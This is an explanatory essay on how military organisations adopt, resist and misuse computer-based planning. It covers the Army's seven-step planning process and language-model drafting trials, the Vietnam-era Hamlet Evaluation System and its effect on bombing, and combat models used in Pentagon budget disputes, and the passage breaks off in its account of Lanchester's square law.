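# How Military Organisations Resist and Misuse Computer-Based Planning

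## How military staffs plan and why organisations resist or misuse computers

Computer-based military planning means using software to collect information about a war, estimate how an operation will go, draft or compare plans, and write the orders to carry them out. Armed forces have done this since the 1960s. The US Defense Department scored the security of Vietnamese villages by computer, the KGB ran a program that estimated the risk of a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and US commands now use the Maven Smart System, which supports targeting.

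Officers have rejected sound advice from planning software and acted on bad advice. Faulty software explains some of these failures, but much of the rest comes from military organisations' rules and career ladders, rivalry between services and pressure from politicians. Officers were also sometimes right to reject the software's advice. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how officers plan, what software can contribute and why large organisations behave as they do.

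### The seven steps of a plan

A commander relies on a staff, the officers who gather information, draft plans and write orders. US Army staffs follow a fixed method, the military decision-making process. *ATP 5-0.2-1*, an Army staff handbook from December 2020, divides it into seven steps. Suppose a division orders one of its brigades, a force of several thousand soldiers, to seize a bridge within 72 hours so that the rest of the division can cross.

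In the first step, receipt of mission, the staff collects maps, the division's order and each section's current record of what it has and can do. The commander then divides the available time. Army practice is to reserve at least two-thirds of it for subordinate units, so the brigade staff gets 24 hours and the battalions below it get 48. The brigade sends those battalions a warning order, a short notice that lets them start preparing.

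Mission analysis comes second. The staff identifies the tasks that the division's order states and those it only implies, such as clearing mines from the approach road. It also studies the ground, the enemy and the limits on the operation. In one drill from the handbook, a brigade holds 200,000 gallons of fuel, enough to move it for another 24 hours, so the staff requests 400,000 more and draws a line on the map beyond which the brigade will not advance if the fuel fails to arrive.

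These two steps are mostly reading, extracting and calculating, so software suits them. In 2026 the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division tried using language models, programs that produce text from patterns learned in large bodies of writing. It did so at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where Army units fight a practised opposing force. *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), an article by three captains on the brigade's staff for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes loading the division's order into a tool that listed tasks, constraints and deadlines. The brigade issued a full warning order within an hour. An experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College, published in Small Wars Journal, also found language models useful for the text-heavy parts of mission analysis, but people still had to check realism, graphics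 and final judgements.

In the third step, the staff draws up courses of action, the candidate plans it will put to the commander for comparison. For the bridge, one plan might be to attack straight down the main road, and another to cross by boat downstream and take the bridge from behind. Planners check each plan against rules of thumb about relative numbers. The handbook gives a minimum of three attackers to one defender for a deliberate attack, so planners would look for six companies to attack two holding the bridge. The same handbook calls such comparisons "subjective at best", because morale, the quality of leaders and the state of equipment are hard to quantify. A plan also has to be achievable with the available resources, worth what it would take to carry out, suited to the problem, complete, and different enough from the other plans to give the commander a choice.

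Software can generate candidate courses of action at this step too. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental program that the Army Research Laboratory built to produce and compare courses of action and ran at a large exercise in July 2026. The Louisiana brigade left this step to its plans officer, who built the concepts by hand at a map with the commander and the operations officer.

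The fourth step is course of action analysis, usually a war game. Officers gather round a map and play the operation in turns, each covering six to eight hours of a brigade's fight. For example, the brigade puts boats in the water, and the intelligence officer, playing the enemy commander, sends a reserve company to the far bank. The brigade then changes its plan to move its artillery forward earlier. Staffs most often settle the result of a turn with a force-ratio calculator, which estimates casualties from the strength of each side. Leaders then correct the estimates for morale and conditions. A full computer simulation can supply more data, but many staffs lack the tools and the specialists. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes how the Command and General Staff College tried language models as an aid to the game. The Army tells players to ignore any sense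 of "what the commander wants" and to avoid defending a plan merely because they wrote it.

In the fifth step the staff compares the plans, often in a table of scores. A worked example in the Army Chemical Review, an Army professional journal, shows how fragile the result can be. The staff ranks two plans on each criterion, 1 for the better and 2 for the worse, multiplies each rank by a weight and adds the results. The plan with the lower total wins. When the example's numbers are applied to the bridge, speed has a weight of 6 and the other criteria have a combined weight of 6. The road attack is faster and the boat crossing is better on everything else, so both plans total 18.

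- Road attack: (6 × 1) + (6 × 2) = 18
- Boat crossing: (6 × 2) + (6 × 1) = 18

On a tie the staff recommends the plan that does better on the most important criterion, so the road attack wins. If the staff lowers the weight on speed to 5, the road attack scores 5 + 12 = 17 and the boat crossing scores 10 + 6 = 16. The lower score wins, so the staff now recommends the boat crossing, though it has learned nothing new about the enemy. A spreadsheet does this arithmetic without slips, but a person chooses the weights, and an officer who favours one plan can choose weights that make it win. The handbook adds that simple scoring can make one gallon of fuel count for as much as one casualty. In April 2016 the U.S. Army corrected errors in its own instructions on weighting in *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014).

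In the sixth step, approval, the commander picks the plan that best fits the mission's purpose and the risk he or she will accept. The commander may also reject every plan or hand the staff a new one. In the seventh step, the staff writes the order and sends it out. The brigade in Louisiana made its largest gain in this step. The plans officer talked through the operation for twenty minutes while a tool transcribed it, and thirty minutes later a language model had turned the transcript into a correctly formatted first draft of the order. The staff produced three complete orders this way, each in about 23 hours.

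Lajeunesse and colleagues list four kinds of error in the drafts: wrong unit names, map lines in reversed order, invented names for control measures, and travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors because they didn't treat any draft as correct until someone had checked it.

Real staffs also depart from the written method. Trainers reported in a U.S. Army lessons-learned handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, that units had lost much of their skill in detailed planning over a decade and often skipped steps when time ran short. The Army wrote a later handbook, *Military Decision-Making Process* (introduced by Kuczynski, 2023), to reverse the same trend. A fair trial of planning software therefore compares it with what hurried staffs do, which may fall well short of the seven written steps.

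### Support, planning and action

A decision support system is software that gathers data and offers assessments or options, which a person may accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when programmers wrote their rules by hand as elaborate decision trees. The Louisiana brigade used one to sort more than 25,000 drone sightings and other reports in ten days, a figure its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, gave reporters (Breaking Defense, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026).

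Automated planning is the use of software to generate, schedule or compare plans that staff officers would otherwise build by hand, as when a program proposes the boat crossing. It usually takes place inside a decision support system, since a person still approves the plan. In automated action, software carries out a step without a person's approval, for example when a gun opens fire by itself on any vehicle on the bridge.

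The difference matters because people can repair a plan before it does harm. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) retells the case of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable only through repairs in the field, and cited programmers whom the Navy flew to its ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. His objection doesn't apply to planning software as long as someone has the time to read the draft and the authority to change it, but that safeguard is lost when a commander signs drafts without reading them.

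### Prediction, judgement and the argument from institutions

Economists who study artificial intelligence break a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) applied that scheme to war in *Prediction and Judgment*. Prediction here means using available information to fill in missing information, such as future weather, the label for an aerial photograph or the next sentence of a draft order. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters.

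Lindsay gives the example of software that may put the chance of rain at 30 per cent but cannot settle whether to carry an umbrella, since that depends on how much a person minds getting wet and how much they mind carrying it. If *p* is the chance of rain, *w* is how much the person minds getting wet and *c* is how much they mind carrying the umbrella, it makes sense to take it when *p* × *w* is greater than *c*. Given the same forecast, with *p* at 0.3 and *c* at 2, a person who rates getting wet at 10 should take the umbrella (3 against 2), while a person who rates it at 5 should leave it at home (1.5 against 2).

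The commander at the bridge is in the same position. Software might estimate that the road attack is more likely to succeed by the deadline and that fewer people will die in the boat crossing. To choose between them, the commander must judge how much a late crossing would harm the division. Strategic judgement is the same task at a higher level. It involves deciding which aims matter, which risks are acceptable and what an opponent's actions mean.

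Some predictions are more reliable than others. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes forecasts based on physical laws from forecasts about people, for which good models and direct observations are scarce. A staff can calculate how long a column of trucks needs to reach a river, but it cannot be certain whether the enemy reserve will counterattack, however much data it collects.

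Lindsay uses these distinctions to argue that machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgement that prediction depends on. Institutions supply both. Shared standards and access rules keep data usable, and settled procedures for resolving disputes give an organisation stable aims. A ride-sharing company can automate its routes and billing because maps follow a standard and it has records of millions of past trips. War tends to remove these conditions because enemies hide and lie, each war differs from the last, and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for.

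Lindsay tests this against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published in 2017 for tasks suited to machine learning. They include large sets of past examples, clear feedback on success, and a problem that changes slowly. A staff planning to attack a bridge has no records of a thousand earlier attacks on it. The staff can easily judge whether the brigade took the bridge, but not whether the attack helped to win the war, and the enemy will defend differently after the first attempt. Tolerance for error is the only condition that looks easier to meet in war than in peace, and Lindsay notes that it disappears in nuclear operations and hostage rescues. He concludes that automation will do best in the most bureaucratic parts of armed forces, such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis, and that armies that rely on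 it will need more human work to keep it running.

The best reply starts from that concession, because an army staff already has the standards and templates that Lindsay requires. The Army fixes the seven planning steps, the paragraphs of an order and the symbols on the map. One can therefore accept his whole theory and still expect software to do most of a staff's work. The eight conditions are also dated. They describe programs that learned one task from a large store of examples, and one condition rules out long chains of reasoning that draw on broad background knowledge, which the language models of 2026 handle routinely. The brigade needed no data on past battles to turn a transcript into an order. Human planners also work from false reports and under disputed aims, so the software should be compared with a tired human staff working under the same conditions.

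Two other works support the reply. Wood and colleagues point out that an objection to one type of military AI often does not apply to another, so an argument against autonomous weapons does not count against a tool that drafts orders. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks, drawing on planning exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, argued that the obstacle is rarely technical and that institutions can change their procedures until the tools work. Lindsay would partly agree, since he expects armies that adopt AI to become more institutionalised.

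His argument remains strong where it concerns the enemy and the purpose of the fight. He expects opponents to feed false data to an army that depends on software and to move the fight to places the software was not trained for. Opponents deceive human staffs too, so this is a stronger reason for checks and alternatives than for a ban. Even with better prediction, someone still has to judge what the bridge is worth.

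### Why organisations refuse or misuse software

An organisation's habits and interests affect how it uses even a tool that fits its task. In *Essence of Decision*, a 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that much of what governments do is the output of organisations following standard procedures. A clinic may keep giving patients a paper form after its online booking system has collected the same answers, because its filing routine starts with the form. A military staff that copies a program's output by hand into its usual briefing slides is also following a routine, and may feel no hostility to the program.

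Hostility to computers is easier to explain when they threaten an organisation's control over its own work. Morton Halperin, in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), described how officials guard what they regard as the core of their organisation's work and often prefer a smaller budget to a larger one that brings outside control. Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), argued that armed services lean towards doctrines that make them bigger, richer and more independent. A university department might similarly reject a shared timetable because the central office would then decide who gets its rooms. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (War on the Rocks, 2019) traces such contests among the US services to a 1948 meeting at Key West, where the Air Force and Navy fought over nuclear bombers.

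The same interests can also make an organisation embrace bad software. Parnas met people who knew the missile-defence program could not be built but wanted it to continue because it might pay for good research. Lindsay thinks services and contractors have a similar incentive today to oversell AI and undervalue the human work behind it.

Some organisations want a system but cannot use it. A small restaurant might buy stock-control software, for example, but go back to checking the fridge within a month because nobody has time to enter the deliveries. Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to exploit it. A 2020 War on the Rocks summary of research on military innovation similarly said that adoption depends more on organisational change and bureaucratic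 politics than on invention.

Metric corruption occurs when a measure loses its value because people are rewarded or punished according to it. If a call centre pays its workers by the number of calls they close, some will hang up on difficult callers. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls the body count in Vietnam, where units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors and one later study found that only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the measure effective. Software adds to the danger because it can turn thousands of falsified reports into a clean chart, and its readers never meet the people who wrote the reports.

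Fear of blame can lead officers to follow a program's advice or to reject it. An officer may follow the advice so that some of the blame falls on the program if things go wrong, much as a doctor may order an unnecessary scan for fear of being sued over a missed tumour. Another officer may reject the advice because only their own signature is on the order. Their response depends on whom the organisation punishes, and for what.

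### Telling prudence from self-interest

Psychologists call the two errors automation bias and algorithm aversion when individuals make them. Automation bias is following a computer's advice when the available evidence shows that it is wrong, as when a driver follows satellite navigation past a "road closed" sign. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a computer's advice when it is right, as when a driver stops using the navigation after one bad route and then gets lost more often. Researchers have measured both in officers. Neither term explains why an officer made the error, and hindsight distorts judgements of both. An officer can sensibly reject advice that later turns out to be correct, so a fair assessment looks at what the officer knew at the time.

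Documents from before the outcome are therefore the most useful evidence. A prudent objector usually names a defect that someone can check and accepts the system once it is fixed, while a self-interested objector tends to find a new defect each time. The refusal at the Louisiana brigade shows how much the stated reason matters. Bell told Breaking Defense that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and so plan badly. Anyone can test that claim by giving a model and a staff the same terrain problems. The three captains gave a different reason for the same refusal. They argued that building a plan draws on the commander's sense of acceptable risk, and that command responsibility is not an administrative task. No test score could answer that objection, so it would still stand if models came to handle terrain well and Bell's no longer applied.

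A second kind of evidence is consistency. Officers who demand a known error rate from software but have never measured the errors in their own plans are applying two standards. A service does the same when it attacks a model whose results threaten its budget and praises that model when the results help. It also matters who objects. An objection is more credible when people with nothing to lose, such as analysts in another service or retired officers without a contract, raise the same fault. Self-interest is the likelier explanation when only the office that would lose control objects and similar offices elsewhere use the system without trouble. Private memoranda that give a different reason from the public one are stronger evidence still.

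This test leaves the brigade's case open. The officers used software heavily for reading, sorting and drafting, which suggests they did not dislike machines in general. But they kept the most prestigious part of the work to themselves, as one would expect from officers protecting their role. A blind comparison of plans made by hand and by software for the same missions would show whether the refusal led to worse plans. It would not show why the officers refused, and even a service with money at stake may have found a real error in a model.

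## Scoring villages in Vietnam: the Hamlet Evaluation System

The Hamlet Evaluation System was a computer record of how firmly the South Vietnamese government controlled each rural settlement. Its monthly files run from January 1967 to January 1974, and American advisers supplied the data until the United States withdrew in 1973. Military staffs in Vietnam rarely planned with it at first, but commanders later considered its grades when choosing targets for air strikes. Officials in Saigon and Washington used its totals to argue that they were winning the war.

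Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense and a former president of the Ford Motor Company, ordered the Hamlet Evaluation System because he could not tell how "pacification" was going. This was the effort to protect rural people from the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, and to win their support for the Saigon government. Army commanders measured progress mainly by counting enemy dead, which did not show who controlled the countryside. According to the geographer Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population*, McNamara asked the CIA for the system in October 1966. He liked a paper scheme that the US Marines used to rate villages, and wanted a computerised version for hamlets, the clusters of houses that make up a village. He also wanted it running by 1 January 1967. Dorothy Clark and Charles Wyman, programmers at a contractor called the Research Analysis Corporation, designed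 it with the CIA officer George Allen in two weeks.

### From worksheet to national percentage

In each district, the American officer who advised the South Vietnamese district chief filled in a monthly worksheet for every hamlet. The worksheet had 18 indicators, three under each of six headings. Three headings covered security: Viet Cong military activity, Viet Cong political activity, and the strength of friendly forces. The other three covered local government, health and education, and the economy. The adviser graded each indicator from E (worst) to A (best). Under "economic improvement programs", for example, E meant that nothing had started and A meant that most programmes were well advanced and popular. Hamlets under Viet Cong control got a V.

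A provincial adviser reviewed the worksheets and sent them to Saigon, where clerks punched one card for each hamlet. A machine then averaged the 18 letter grades into one. With A worth 5 points and E worth 1, a hamlet that scored D on all nine security indicators and B on all nine development indicators would average (9 × 2 + 9 × 4) ÷ 18 = 3, which is a C. Anyone who saw only the C could not tell that the hamlet was dangerous but scored well on development.

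The grades were used to make a set of maps and to calculate the percentage of the national population that was "relatively secure". On the maps, a computer printed each hamlet's letter at its location, using a program by Howard Fisher of Harvard. To get the percentage, officials divided the number of people living in hamlets graded A, B or C by the total population. The people in the dangerous hamlet in the example would therefore have counted as relatively secure.

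Clark and Wyman's own 1967 report gives the number of hamlets as 11,355, and the surviving data files are consistent with that. According to the US National Archives' *List of Scanned Documentation* (2023), the file for 1967 holds 151,814 monthly records, or about 12,650 a month, but it covers villages as well as hamlets. For the second half of 1969 the archive lists the two separately, and the hamlet records average about 11,750 a month.

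### The advisers' incentives

Much of what historians know about how advisers chose their letter grades comes from *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* by Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968). The US Army hired their firm, the Simulmatics Corporation, to test the ratings. From August 1967 its team interviewed advisers in 40 districts, about 18 per cent of those that had advisers.

Advisers had little time for each hamlet. On average they spent 12.3 hours a month compiling their information, choosing the letters and doing the paperwork, though one took 45 minutes and another 40 hours. An average district had about 48 hamlets, so each hamlet got roughly 15 minutes. Advisers were supposed to visit their hamlets, but a third visited fewer than 60 per cent of them in a month. Only one of the six advisers with 80 or more hamlets visited at least 80 per cent.

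The advisers depended on Vietnamese officials for the rest. Thirty of the 40 advisers named the district chief as a source, and 22 had no training in Vietnamese. In 70 per cent of the districts, advisers said their only sources besides their own observation were Vietnamese. District chiefs had an interest in good grades for their districts, but only two advisers reported that a chief had pressed them to change a rating, and both said they had refused.

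Career concerns could also have influenced advisers' ratings, because the provincial officer who reviewed the ratings also wrote the adviser's performance report. Every provincial officer whom Pool and colleagues interviewed denied marking advisers up or down according to their hamlets' grades, and only one adviser admitted to considering how a superior would react to the ratings. Officers would be expected to give such answers to a team working for the Army, even when promised anonymity. But the team also examined the ratings and did not find the steady rise over an adviser's tour that would be expected if advisers were manufacturing progress. It could not rule out that advisers left bad news unreported, and it warned that the temptation would grow as the ratings became more prominent.

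Others thought advisers already had a strong temptation to inflate their grades. Belcher, citing a study of pacification by Corson, Legere and colleagues (1972), writes that superiors pressed advisers to show improvement, which gave them a reason to overstate progress. The evidence that deliberate inflation was widespread in 1967 is weak. But an adviser who had 15 minutes, spoke no Vietnamese and had a district chief at hand could still grade a hamlet too favourably without meaning to.

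### How reliable were the ratings?

To test the letter grades, the Simulmatics team sent Vietnamese university students to 106 hamlets in 28 of the districts. They interviewed 543 residents and 66 hamlet officials without knowing how the adviser had rated each hamlet. Analysts turned the answers into grades on the same scale and used the correlation coefficient to compare them with the adviser's. The coefficient is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

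| Source compared with the adviser | All indicators | Security only | Development only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet residents | 0.07 | not available | not available |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Simulmatics analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" for districts and for the country as a whole, and reasonably reliable on security trends. They did not think it reliable enough for planning hamlet by hamlet. Advisers were more optimistic than the other sources about development, but not about security.

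The team's favourable verdict rests partly on a generous standard. They stressed that most of the paired ratings were within one letter of each other. But advisers gave 99 per cent of the hamlets in the sample a B, C or D, so a person who gave every hamlet a C would almost always have been within one letter of the adviser's rating. Advisers and residents were within one letter in 68.9 per cent of hamlets, and by the team's own calculation, chance alone would have produced 66.8 per cent.

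The students also could not safely enter hamlets rated E or V, and leaving out the worst cases makes the correlation look weaker than it would be across the whole country. Residents may have been guarded too. Representative John Tunney, who reported to Congress on the system in December 1968, pointed out that villagers risked their lives by discussing security with a foreigner in uniform. He added that advisers left after twelve months and that their replacements arrived with little training. He summed up the system as "garbage in, garbage out". The security correlation of 0.53 suggests that he overstated the problem, since worthless data would not have produced that much agreement between two separate sets of ratings.

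At most of the corps headquarters that ran the war in each region, a major or captain read the reports and used them for briefing slides. Some officers complained about practical faults, such as maps that were too small and a scoring scheme that was too complicated. Others distrusted the ratings, or believed that computers could not capture this kind of war. Pool and colleagues rightly called this last belief a prejudice, because no improvement in the data would have changed it. Distrust of the ratings was more justified, at least for anyone choosing between individual hamlets, and the team's own results supported it.

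### Selling progress, and the Tet Offensive

President Johnson's White House wanted figures it could show to the public. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) identifies the hamlet ratings and estimates of enemy strength as the systems that policymakers and generals created to measure progress. In the autumn of 1967 the administration campaigned to convince Americans that the war was going well, and it cited the growing share of people in secure hamlets among its evidence.

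At a press conference in Saigon on 1 December 1967, reporters challenged Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification effort, about that share. The system showed about 500,000 more people under government control than a year earlier, and about the same number had fled to refugee camps over the same period. Belcher recounts that Komer did not deny that these might be the same people. He replied that refugees who came into secure areas did improve the security figure.

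Displacing people could raise a district's security percentage even if every adviser reported honestly. Suppose 6,000 of a district's 10,000 people live in secure hamlets, so that the district is 60 per cent secure. Bombing then drives 1,000 people out of a Viet Cong hamlet and into a camp beside a government garrison. The district is now 70 per cent secure, although the government has gained no hamlets and the refugees may hate it. Allen, who had helped to design the system, said in 1985 that about 2,000 hamlets had disappeared during the war, which he blamed largely on American military operations and bombing.

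On the eve of the Tet Offensive, the system rated about 67 per cent of the population as living in relatively secure hamlets. The offensive began on 30 January 1968, when Viet Cong and North Vietnamese forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities. By the end of February the figure had fallen to about 60 per cent, with over a million fewer people rated as living in relatively secure hamlets. It rose above its January level before the end of the year.

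Advisers were describing conditions over the past month and nobody had asked them to forecast an attack, so the criticism that the system failed to predict Tet is weak. The enemy also aimed mainly at the cities, which hamlet ratings barely covered. The drop in February counts in the system's favour, since it shows that advisers would report bad news when it was plain enough. The stronger criticism is that officials had presented "relatively secure" as a sign that the enemy was losing. A hamlet would get the same grade for a quiet month whether the Viet Cong were weak or were preparing for something else.

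### Moving the scoring to a computer

After the studies of 1968, the Defense Department hired a consulting firm to make the ratings more objective. The new version, HES-70, began in July 1969 and ran alongside the old one until the end of that year. Advisers had chosen the grades themselves under the old system. Under HES-70 they answered factual questions, and a computer at headquarters calculated the score.

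Two economists, Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed the method from data tapes and uncatalogued papers. There were 169 questions, some monthly and some quarterly. Most of them fed into 19 "submodels", each covering one topic. For every submodel the computer began by assuming that a hamlet was equally likely to belong to any of five classes, from A to E. It then revised those probabilities after each answer by Bayes's rule, a formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence:

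new probability of a class = (old probability × chance of this answer in that class) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all five classes)

In an invented example with two questions, the adviser reports that no guerrillas entered the hamlet last month and that the hamlet chief sleeps there at night. Each of the five classes starts with a probability of 0.2. The chance of the first answer in an A hamlet is 0.9, and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The products for all five classes add up to 0.5, so the new probability that the hamlet is in class A is 0.18 ÷ 0.5 = 0.36. The computer does the same for the other four classes, then updates all five probabilities using the second answer.

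| Class | Points | Chance of "no guerrillas" | Probability after first answer | Chance of "chief sleeps there" | Probability after second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| D | 2 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| E | 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Next, the computer multiplies each final probability by the points for its class and adds the results, which gives 4.48 if the probabilities are not rounded first. It rounds the total to the nearest whole number, 4, so the hamlet gets a B on this submodel. Finally, it combines the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one grade. When it combines two, it takes their average and rounds down, so a 5 and a 4 make a 4.

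The redesign removed some distortions. Under the old system, one adviser's B might be another's C, so a district's grades could change merely because a new adviser arrived. An adviser who wanted a better grade could write one down. After the redesign, the same answers produced the same grade everywhere, and an adviser who wanted to cheat had to falsify specific facts that a successor might check.

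But the computer could not check whether an answer was true. Suppose guerrillas did enter the hamlet in the example, but the district chief told the adviser that they had not. The true answer would have given a score of 3.16, a C, and the false one would have raised the grade to a B. The method also treated each answer as separate evidence, so if the district chief supplied both answers, the calculation counted one person's word twice and overstated the certainty of the result. Refugees in a guarded camp still added to the secure population.

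The "chance" columns were another weakness. The designers got these numbers by surveying officers, using a form that read "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". Dell and Querubin found that the officers' estimates varied widely. The designers discarded the most extreme estimates and averaged the rest. Small differences in these guesses could change a grade. If the officers had put the chance that the chief sleeps in a B hamlet at 0.4 instead of 0.5, the score in the example would be 4.504, which rounds up to an A.

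The redesign also did not give advisers more time or experience. Warnock (2019) recalls in *Bill Warnock’s War Story # 6* that in 1972 he had to complete a district's quarterly report from a computer printout during a short stay there, in the middle of a major North Vietnamese offensive.

### When the grade chose where bombs fell

The new score also affected where American aircraft dropped bombs. Commanders planned most air strikes in South Vietnam in advance, and they considered a hamlet's security grade along with enemy movements and the position of friendly troops. They saw the final letter grade but not the decimals behind it. Two hamlets with almost identical answers could therefore look different to them if one scored just below a rounding threshold and the other just above.

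Dell and Querubin used this accident to measure the effects of bombing. Hamlets just below a threshold were much like those just above it before the computer assigned their grades, but were significantly more likely to be bombed afterwards. The difference did not appear during the 1969 trial, when the computer calculated grades but nobody sent them to planners. This is good evidence that the letter grade itself influenced the strikes.

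Compared with no strikes, an average amount of bombing raised the probability that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, in a sample where 38 per cent had one. It also made the local government less likely to collect taxes. Worse security then lowered the hamlet's next grade, which made further bombing more likely. Planners put too much trust in a letter grade that depended on officers' guesses and a rounding rule, and nothing in the system showed them that their response to bad grades was producing more of them.

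### Were the data worth having?

Belcher argues that the long dispute over the ratings' accuracy neglects their effects. Commanders acted as though the ratings were true, and in his view reducing village life to data was itself a form of violence because it made rural people easier to target. The bombing results support the claim about how commanders behaved, but they don't show that recording hamlets in a database must lead to harm, since planners could have used the same records to see that the strikes were backfiring.

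In *No Sure Victory* (2011), the historian Gregory Daddis argued that the people who collected the data worked hard, and he blamed the failure on readers who relied on summary statistics without asking what they implied about policy. This fits the evidence better than the idea that advisers made the numbers up. It also explains why the redesign achieved so little among senior officials. The grades became more consistent, but they still did not show whether South Vietnam could survive without American troops. By 1970 the United States believed that 93 per cent of the rural population lived in relatively secure villages, and five years later the North Vietnamese army took Saigon with tanks and artillery.

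Thomas Thayer, who analysed the ratings at the Pentagon during the war, defended them in *War Without Fronts* (1985) as a useful guide to trends. Political scientists have since found patterns that would be hard to explain if the ratings were noise. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009) used them to test a theory that killing in civil wars depends on who controls the territory. As the theory predicts, the insurgents singled out individual victims mostly where they were dominant but lacked full control. Some of this match could be artificial, because the same advisers reported both the violence and the signs of control. Dell and Querubin made a better check by comparing the hamlet data with military records and with opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, and the three sources gave consistent results.

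These findings are compatible with Daddis's criticism. Random errors tend to cancel out when a researcher compares thousands of hamlets. They also tend to cancel out in a national percentage, but errors that mostly lean one way do not, such as those caused by counting refugees as a success. In *The Haunting Rhymes of America’s Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, Bithorn (2014) argued that US forces in Afghanistan should adopt a similar system because commanders there paid too much attention to enemy activity. His case is reasonable for anyone prepared to study the answers behind the grades.

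During the war, a few officials worked from the advisers' answers instead of the official grades. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had a Vietnam Special Studies Group that tried to determine who controlled the countryside. According to NARA's description of the later data file, the group's staff selected ten of the advisers' answers, combined them three months at a time, and sorted the hamlets into ten categories of their own. One member, a diplomat, recalled in Small Wars Journal that the work took seven months and meant following Kissinger's instructions over those of a State Department superior, who then wrote a performance evaluation that nearly ended the diplomat's career.

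## Combat models in Pentagon budget disputes

A computer combat model is a program that takes figures describing two forces and estimates how a battle or war between them would go. Combat models mostly covered wars that nobody had fought, above all a Soviet attack on West Germany, whereas the Hamlet Evaluation System graded a war that advisers could see around them. The US Defense Department used the models' results to help decide how many tanks, aircraft and divisions to pay for. By 1980 it was spending about $250 million a year on quantitative studies.

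McNamara created much of the demand for combat models in the 1960s. He wanted to judge every programme by what it added to a mission that several services shared. The right number of Navy missile submarines, for example, would depend on how many bombers and land-based missiles the Air Force had. Such comparisons needed estimates of what each force would achieve in war. New weapons had no combat record, and realistic tests of expensive ones were sometimes impractical, according to *DOD Simulations* by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Models supplied the estimates instead, and the services ran their own to support their budget requests. The Army still did so in 1999, when, as GAO's *Force Structure* reports, it simulated two nearly simultaneous wars to work out what support troops it needed.

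### How a model runs a war

GAO's *Models, Data, And War* (1980) describes four models of fighting across a whole region such as central Europe. The user first enters each side's weapons, the terrain, the supplies and the rules for moving units. IDAGAM needed 40,000 of these entries, and VECTOR, a more detailed model, needed 212,250.

The program divides the front into sectors, each holding perhaps a division of about 17,000 soldiers. Most of the models combine the weapons in a sector into a single score for each side. The program uses the ratio of the two scores to calculate the day's losses and how far the front line moves. It subtracts the losses and repeats the calculation for the next 12 or 24 hours. The output is a daily record of ground lost, casualties, and ammunition and equipment used up. An analyst can then add 200 tanks, run the simulation again and present the difference in results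 as the value of the tanks.

A combat model's results depend heavily on the scores it assigns to weapons. J. A. Stockfisch was an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. His *Models, Data, and War* (1975) traced the scores to field exercises, where umpires needed a quick way to decide who had won. A 1973 Army manual gave a rifle 1 point at 300 metres, a machine gun 6, a tank 32 and a TOW anti-tank missile launcher 60. On that scale, one launcher is worth 60 rifles even when a commander has to clear infantry out of a village. Stockfisch concluded that nobody knew enough about war to say how many rifles or howitzers a tank was worth. An office that raised the score for tanks would make a tank-heavy army look stronger before the simulation began.

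The loss figures were also based on little evidence. In IDAGAM, a force that attacked a prepared defence with a 3-to-1 advantage lost 1.3 per cent of its soldiers a day and the defender lost 2.1 per cent, so a defending division of 17,000 would lose 357 soldiers on the first day. The curves behind these percentages came from 37 battles: 15 on Okinawa, 11 in Korea, 9 in Italy and only 2 in France.

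### Lanchester's square law

Other models calculate losses with equations that grew out of the work of Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published his theory in 1914. His best-known result, the square law, assumes that every unit can aim at the enemy and shifts its fire as soon as it destroys a target. Let *A* and *B* be the number of units left on each side, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which one unit on each side destroys enemy units. In each short period:

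- side A loses *b* × *B* units
- side B loses *a* × *A* units

By calculus, *a* × *A*² then falls at the rate 2 × *a* × *A* × *b* × *B*, and *b* × *B*² falls at exactly the same rate. The gap between the two quantities never changes, so the side that starts with the larger one still has units left when the other has none. If *E* is the effectiveness of a B unit compared with an A unit, the winner is the side with the larger of these two strengths:

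- strength of A = *A*²
- strength of B = *E* × *B*²

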